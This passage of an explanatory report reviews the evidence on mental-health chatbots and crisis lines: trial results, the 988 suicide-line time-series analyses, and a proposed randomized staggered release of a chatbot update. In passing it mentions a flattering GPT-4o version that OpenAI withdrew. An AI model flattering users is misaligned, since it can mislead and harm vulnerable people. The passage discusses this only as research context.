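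Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments that are relevant to every trial that assigns people to a chatbot. Participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Among the 944 people analysed, those who had asked for the AI and got it found the conversation more empathetic and enjoyable than people who talked to a human did, but those who had wanted a human and got the AI did not. Another model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both cases, so the difference probably came from what people had hoped for.

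### Whether benefits last

Quan and colleagues cite the review by He and colleagues as having found significant short-term effects on depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. The original is less clear-cut. These are its effects in standard deviations, with positive numbers favouring the AI:

| | At the end of the programme | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| General distress | 0.33 (0.20 to 0.45) | 0.39 (0.19 to 0.59) |
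| Depression | 0.29 (0.20 to 0.38) | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) |
| General anxiety | 0.29 (0.21 to 0.36) | 0.08 (−0.04 to 0.20) |
| Stress | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.41) | 0.09 (−0.12 to 0.29) |
| Quality of life | 0.27 (0.16 to 0.39) | −0.04 (−0.19 to 0.11) |

Distress and depression were still significantly lower at follow-up. The review's discussion also lists reduced stress as a lasting benefit, but the review's interval for stress includes zero. "Long-term" overstates how long the trials followed people, since 17 of the 32 had no follow-up and another seven stopped within eight weeks. The effect on depression was 0.26 at 9 to 16 weeks afterwards and 0.01 at 17 weeks or more. The benefit may have worn off after about four months, although the two figures come from different trials.

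These trials provide little evidence about current chatbots. The review by He and colleagues covered studies up to May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and only half of the trials tested a chatbot in the ordinary sense. The others used animated characters, virtual reality, or avatars for people who hear voices. Dropout was higher in the control groups (58%) than in the AI groups (39%), but one trial that lost 2,214 of its 2,668 participants accounts for most of the dropout. In the other trials, about 22% of people dropped out.

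The newer review by Gong and colleagues, whose literature search ran to February 2026, shows a similar pattern. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.55 standard deviations at the end of the programme and 0.32 at follow-up (0.09 to 0.55). For anxiety, the reductions were 0.26 and 0.19, and the second was not statistically significant (−0.04 to 0.43). Twenty-seven trials supplied the end-of-programme figure for depression but only nine supplied the follow-up figure, so the decline could partly reflect differences between the trials that measured depression at follow-up and those that didn't. The longest follow-up was six months. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of all this evidence as low or very low.

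Sixteen of those 29 chatbots followed fixed rules. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pooled AI-based ones separately and found a reduction of 0.40 standard deviations in depression and practically none in anxiety. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* concludes that robust evidence is still lacking for chatbots built on large language models, the kind most people now use. Of the individual trials, Kai's gives the best evidence that a benefit can outlast the programme, but its result needs repeating against a comparison treatment that works.

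### The people these trials leave out

None of the recent trials specifically recruited suicidal people. Kai's trial recruited students with mild to moderate distress, and Flourish's recruited a non-clinical sample of students. Kirk's participants came from the general public and picked topics from a menu. Kirk and colleagues caution that a trial of ordinary people cannot measure the risks suggested by reports of mental health crises among vulnerable users.

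Some participants will have been at risk anyway. Cachia and colleagues cite a national survey in which 11% of American students had considered suicide in the past year. If their own sample was typical, about 53 of the 486 students had, or roughly 27 in each group. A comparison of groups that small could reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. Far fewer people would have been in immediate danger. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% a week applied to the 2,028 people in Kirk's trial, about three of them would have shown signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

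Harm to such a small group would not show up in the average. Suppose the warm chatbot made 2% of its users severely worse, by a full standard deviation, and had no effect on anyone else. Average emotional health would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, which is within the interval of −0.05 to 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues reported. These questionnaires also would not have counted suicide attempts, and even the outpatient trial of more than 18,000 people was too small to measure effects on self-harm precisely.

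According to a press release on EurekAlert!, Kai's software also alerts a human support team, available at any hour, when it detects acute distress or risk. The trial of distressed students therefore tested the chatbot and the team together. If the team stepped in when students got worse, it contributed to the results, and a chatbot without such a team might do worse with the same students.

Crisis conversations also happen in different circumstances from those in Kirk's study, where participants chatted on weekdays as part of a paid routine. Someone who opens a chatbot at three in the morning may have wanted a person and found nobody awake, which makes them more like the people in Shi's experiments who asked for a human and got an AI. Those people did not find the AI better than a stranger.

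For the same reasons, the disappointing results don't show that a chatbot is useless in a crisis. A lift in mood that is gone by the next day does little for a student's well-being over a term, but a few calmer hours might keep someone alive if their suicidal urge would have eased by morning. A well-being questionnaire four weeks later would not show whether the conversation had kept them alive.

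## Comparing whole populations before and after a service changes

The American crisis line switched to the number 988 across the whole country in July 2022, so researchers had no group still using the old service to compare with the new line's callers. Instead, they could use death certificates from the years before and after the change to check whether fewer people had died than expected from the earlier trend.

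### Projecting the earlier trend

This design is an interrupted time series. Researchers fit a trend to the outcome before the change, extend it past that date, and compare it with what happened. The extended trend stands in for the counterfactual. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, describe both periods with one equation, which they later fixed in a 2020 corrigendum:

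Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

Here Y is the outcome in month T, T₀ is the month of the change, and X is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The coefficient β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the monthly rise or fall before the change, β₂ is the immediate effect of the change, and β₃ is its effect on the slope.

Suppose a country starts with 1,000 suicides a month, the number rises by two each month, and a new service opens in month 60. If the earlier trend continued, there would be 1,144 suicides in month 72. If the service immediately prevents 30 a month (β₂ = −30), and that number grows by three each month (β₃ = −3), there will be 1,144 − 30 − 3 × 12 = 1,078, or 66 fewer. The 2016 version of the equation multiplied β₃ by T instead of T − T₀. It would fit the same data equally well, but with β₂ = +150, which a reader could easily mistake for an immediate jump in suicides.

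The gap is an effect of the service only if the earlier trend would otherwise have continued. Slow influences, such as an ageing population, cause little trouble because they are already part of the trend. Sudden changes, such as a recession, a change in how coroners record deaths, or another prevention programme that starts in the same month, can produce a gap by themselves. Researchers also have to allow for the seasons, or they may compare a winter with a summer. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise deciding beforehand whether to expect a sudden effect, a gradual one or a delay. Researchers who choose after looking at the data are more likely to mistake chance for an effect.

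### Suicides among young people after 988

Patel, Liu and Jena applied the method to the 988 line in a JAMA research letter, described in AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026). They fitted a seasonal ARIMA model to suicides from 1999 until the launch. This type of model predicts each month from earlier months and the usual seasonal pattern. For July 2022 to December 2024, it projected 39,901 suicides among people aged 15 to 34 (confidence interval 38,924 to 40,878). The actual number was 35,529, which is 4,372 (11%) fewer.

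Deaths clearly fell below the projection, but the projection may have been too high because it was based on a long rise continuing. In this age group, the suicide rate rose from about 11 per 100,000 in 2010 to nearly 18 in 2022, then fell to about 15, according to Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026). The confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that the rate was about to start falling anyway.

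The pandemic was also ending around 2022, and schools, churches and social media companies were introducing prevention programmes. *Youth Suicides Declined After Creation of National Hotline*, a New York Times story carried by the Miami Herald, quotes Jonathan Singer, a professor of social work, who called the fall encouraging but said that "we don't have a good explanation as to why". ChatGPT appeared four months after the new number, so the measured difference in suicides also includes any effect of chatbots, good or bad.

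Patel's team repeated the analysis without the pandemic years and still found fewer deaths than expected. This is a good answer to the suggestion that suicides merely returned to their pre-pandemic trend, but it still depends on the assumption that the trend would have kept rising.

The choice of age group is another reason for caution. Patel told the Harvard Gazette that the effect looked slight when the researchers first examined all ages, and that the large fall appeared when they split the data by age. With enough subgroups, one is likely to show a large fall by chance. The youngest adults were a sensible group to examine, since they used 988 most, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 4,372 deaths. But the result would be more convincing if the researchers had named the group in advance. The gap equals about 3.5% of suicides at all ages over the same period.

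### Why deaths fell even where calls grew little

The researchers also compared the ten states where answered calls grew most with the ten where they grew least:

| | Largest growth | Smallest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Answered calls a month, before | 32,635 | 39,835 |
| Answered calls a month, after | 80,338 | 49,226 |
| Growth in calls | 146.2% | 23.6% |
| Suicides below projection, ages 15 to 34 | 18.2% (15.2% to 21.1%) | 10.6% (7.9% to 13.2%) |

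The difference between the groups is consistent with calls preventing deaths, and AJMC suggests a dose-response relationship, in which more calls bring a larger fall in deaths. But calls grew only a sixth as much in the low-growth states as in the high-growth states, while deaths fell more than half as much. A straight line through the two groups gives a fall of about 9% for a state with no growth in calls. If that line is right, most of the national fall of 11% would have happened without the extra calls.

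The other 30 states fit a dose-response relationship even less well. The high-growth group has about 17% of the US population and the low-growth group about 22%. If their shares of expected deaths were roughly the same, and the groups' projections add up to the national one, the fall in the remaining states must have been about 9%, slightly less than in the states where calls grew least.

The 988 line could have reduced deaths without many more calls. The launch came with $1.5 billion for staff and capacity, so counsellors may have given better help on each call. Some people may also have felt safer knowing the number, even if they never used it. Alternatively, deaths may have been falling everywhere for reasons unrelated to 988, in which case the projection was too high for every state.

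The extra fall in the high-growth states may not be due to calls either. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who studies mental health policy, points out in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* that states with high uptake may also spend more on other prevention. But errors in the call data may have hidden part of a real link. Until November 2024, the network assigned callers to states by their phone numbers (Purtle, Mauri and colleagues, 2025, *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*), so a student in New York with a Texas number would have counted as a caller from Texas. *Interpreting Between-State Variation in 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Call Volume Rates* gives this misclassification as a reason for care when comparing states.

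The small number of people who use 988 also limits how many deaths calls alone could have prevented. Purtle and colleagues estimate that about 1.6% of the population contacted it in 2024. *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use the line. If that share also applied to young people who would otherwise have died, and every conversation had saved a life, suicides would have fallen by at most 20%. A fall of 18.2% would therefore require conversations to save about nine in ten of those who called. Young people use 988 more than others, and a friend may call on someone's behalf, but calls alone are still unlikely to explain the whole fall in those states.

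### Older people, cancer and England

Patel called the study's comparisons a "gut check" in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026). Three of them work roughly as negative controls, which are comparisons that should show no effect if the study's method is sound. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), a good negative control must be unaffected by the intervention but affected by whatever might bias the main result.

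Among people aged 65 and over, who use 988 less, suicides were 4.5% below projection. Some older people do call, so this comparison doesn't fully meet the first condition. If the whole 4.5% came from national changes that affected young people equally, the fall that could be due to 988 would shrink from 11% to about 7%, or some 2,600 deaths. This adjustment is too large if 988 caused part of the fall among older people, and too small if the end of the pandemic helped the young more than the old.

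Cancer deaths did not change. A crisis line can't prevent cancer, so this comparison meets the first condition, but it largely fails the second because optimism after the pandemic or a prevention programme in schools would not have changed cancer deaths either. The check can detect an error in the population figures or a general change in young people's death rate, but critics have proposed neither explanation. Homicides of young people might be a better control, because they also rose during the pandemic and a crisis line probably has little effect on them.

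England is the most useful of the three comparisons. It had the same pandemic and the same chatbots but no comparable change to its crisis line, and suicides among young people did not fall in the same way. This counts against explanations that apply to both countries, but it can't rule out specifically American ones, such as school programmes or state spending. *Negative controls* points out that a null result can also come from two biases that cancel out. For example, the end of the pandemic could have reduced suicides in England while rising living costs increased them by a similar amount, leaving the total unchanged.

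More recent figures do little to settle the matter. Suicides at all ages fell from 2022 to 2024 and then rose by nearly 250 in 2025, according to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026). KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that contacts with 988 kept growing and by March 2026 were almost 50% higher than two years before. The rise in suicides is weak evidence against 988, because there were 48,824 suicides in 2024, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Suicide deaths in the United States rose in 2025* (2026), and a total that large can easily change by 250 from one year to the next by chance. An update for people aged 15 to 34 would be a better test.

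The study makes it fairly likely that 988 and the investment around it prevented some deaths among young people, but it is much weaker evidence that the number was 4,372.

### A song named after the number

In April 2017, the American rapper Logic released "1-800-273-8255", a song about a suicidal person who calls the crisis line. The title was the line's phone number at the time. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (BMJ, 2021) studied the 34 days when the song got the most attention, which followed its release and Logic's performances at two awards shows. They used Twitter posts to decide when each burst of attention had ended.

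The line received 9,915 more calls than projected over those days, a rise of 6.9%. There were also 245 fewer suicides than projected, a fall of 5.5% (confidence interval 0.8% to 10.1%). The researchers allowed for other events that might have affected suicides, including the deaths of several celebrities and a television series that critics said portrayed suicide unsafely.

The rise in calls is convincing, since it appeared after each of the three events and was largest after the one that attracted the most posts. The evidence for a fall in suicides is weaker, because the fall was statistically significant only when the researchers combined all three events, not after any single one. They had planned that combination in advance, which is reassuring, but when they added two smaller events, only the rise in calls remained significant.

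The extra calls also can't easily explain the size of the fall. There was one fewer suicide for every 40 extra calls, but only about one in 240 of the high-risk young callers in the Beijing study is known to have died by suicide during follow-up. If the song prevented 36 suicides, the lower end of the confidence interval, that would be one for every 275 extra calls. So the song may have prevented far fewer than 245 suicides, or it may have helped people who never called. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues discuss earlier trials in which stories of people who survive a crisis reduced suicidal thoughts in some listeners and readers.

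### What a total cannot reveal

Neither study can show which conversations helped. A death certificate doesn't record whether the person called a crisis line, and nobody knows which people are alive because of 988. The same national fall in deaths could come from slightly better help on every call, or from excellent help on some calls and harmful replies on others. It could also come from people who saw the number on a poster and called a friend instead.

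The total also cannot show which part of the change mattered, because the short number, the money, the new staff and the publicity arrived together. In July 2025, the government changed only one part of the line when it ended the specialised service for young LGBTQ+ people, who had accounted for about 10% of contacts. Lopez Bernal and colleagues note that withdrawing an intervention can be a good test, because the outcome should reverse if the intervention had worked. But American death records generally don't show sexual orientation, so researchers cannot easily tell whether deaths rose in the group that lost the service.

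Researchers can make a better comparison when a service opens in different places at different times. Newton, Beetham and Busch (2025), in *Is access to crisis teams associated with changes in behavioral health mortality?*, studied teams of professionals who assess people in crisis. Between 2014 and 2019, 250 American counties gained such a team and 238 lost one. The researchers compared changes in those counties with changes elsewhere over the same years. They also repeated the analysis with randomly chosen dates to check that the method didn't produce effects where there were none.

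Gaining a team had no clear association with suicides (rate ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.99 to 1.08). Drug overdose deaths fell by 7%, which the researchers had less reason to expect from a mental health crisis service. They could not tell whether any of the people who died or survived had met a team.

### Releasing a chatbot update in stages

Comparing national suicide deaths before and after an AI update would rarely work, even though AI companies have millions of users and know the exact date of every change. Suppose the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had affected users for four days. About 540 people die by suicide in the United States in four days, and chance often moves that number by 20 or 30. The update would have had to change the national number by almost a tenth to be noticeable. Even when an update stays in place longer, another usually follows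 before there have been enough deaths to detect an effect.

A company can do something the American government could not do with 988, which is to decide by chance who gets the change first. If some users also agreed to record linkage, researchers could follow individuals instead of national totals. A workable study would need these steps:

1. The company chooses one country and one change, such as a model that replies differently in a crisis, and postpones other changes that might affect the result.
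2. It invites a broad sample of adult users to let researchers link their accounts to health and death records. It doesn't invite only people who have mentioned suicide, because the invitation would then reveal what they had written.
3. An independent body matches accounts to records. It receives no chats, and the company receives no health records.
4. Chance decides when each person gets the new version.
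5. The researchers publish their outcome and analysis in advance, then compare everyone according to their assigned date, including people who stop using the chatbot.

Suppose a company invites 80 million American adults, 8 million agree, and the independent body can match 6 million of them. In the three months before the first release, software had flagged 60,000 of these people for conversations about suicide. It is important to use flags from before the release, because the new version might change who mentions suicide. The researchers divide the 60,000 at random into three groups of 20,000, who get the new version in January, May or September. The table gives the number in each group who go to hospital after harming themselves (all these figures are invented):

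| | January–April | May–August | September–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version from January | 340 | 272 | 204 |
| New version from May | 400 | 272 | 204 |
| New version from September | 400 | 320 | 204 |

A fair estimate compares the two groups over the same months. The May group had 15% fewer hospital visits than the September group in both periods, with 340 against 400 in the first and 272 against 320 in the second. The confidence interval for this reduction would run from about 7% to 23%. A company that looked only at the May group would see visits fall from 400 to 272 after the release and wrongly credit the new version with the whole 32% drop. Some of that drop was regression to the mean, which also lowered visits in the September group from 400 to 320 over the same months, before those users had the new version.

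By September everyone has the new version, so the study can measure its effect over eight months at most. A longer delay would allow a longer follow-up, but it would be hard to justify if early results suggested that the new version was safer. There would be too few deaths to compare, with about seven per group in four months even if these users had seven times the ordinary suicide rate. Detecting a 15% reduction in deaths would take nearly 2 million such users per group, according to the sample-size formula for rare events.

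Ascertainment bias could also distort the hospital figures if the new version changed how many people sought care. The researchers would therefore need to send a questionnaire to a random sample from each group and count the most severe injuries separately.

### Obstacles

Privacy is the most serious obstacle. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and someone could lose a job or custody of a child if a leak connected those chats to their hospital file. Separating the two sets of data reduces this risk, although the matching body would still hold a list of users and their medical histories. People who fear involuntary hospitalisation would probably refuse consent, and they may respond differently to a chatbot that urges them to call a helpline. The random release dates would keep the comparison fair among those who agreed, but the result might not apply to the rest, which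 is also a limitation of donated transcripts.

Many accounts contain only an email address, which hospitals may not have. To match people reliably, researchers would need a name and date of birth, and a wrong match would replace the user's outcome with a stranger's. Some people share an account or use several. Others would use another company's chatbot during a crisis, so their outcomes would partly depend on a product the study didn't cover.

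A study across many countries would have to handle different privacy laws, record systems and definitions of self-harm. Starting in a country such as Denmark, where residents have a personal number that appears in their health records, would be simpler. But Denmark's whole population is about 6 million, no more than the number of matched users in the American example, so a study there would have far fewer participants in crisis.

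Death records also arrive late, because officials may need months to decide whether a death was a suicide. American figures for 2025 were still provisional in September 2026. By the time the figures were final, the company might have retired the model. If the company had recorded exactly what each group received, researchers could still learn whether a general change, such as asking directly about suicide, had helped.

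The company would control almost everything the researchers needed, including the release dates, the flags and the list of users. It could stop the study after a bad early result or publish only the favourable outcomes. Publishing the plan in advance would make selective reporting easier to spot, and a contract could give the researchers the right to publish whatever they found. Outsiders can't run such a study without the company's cooperation, because public death records don't show who used a chatbot or which version they used.
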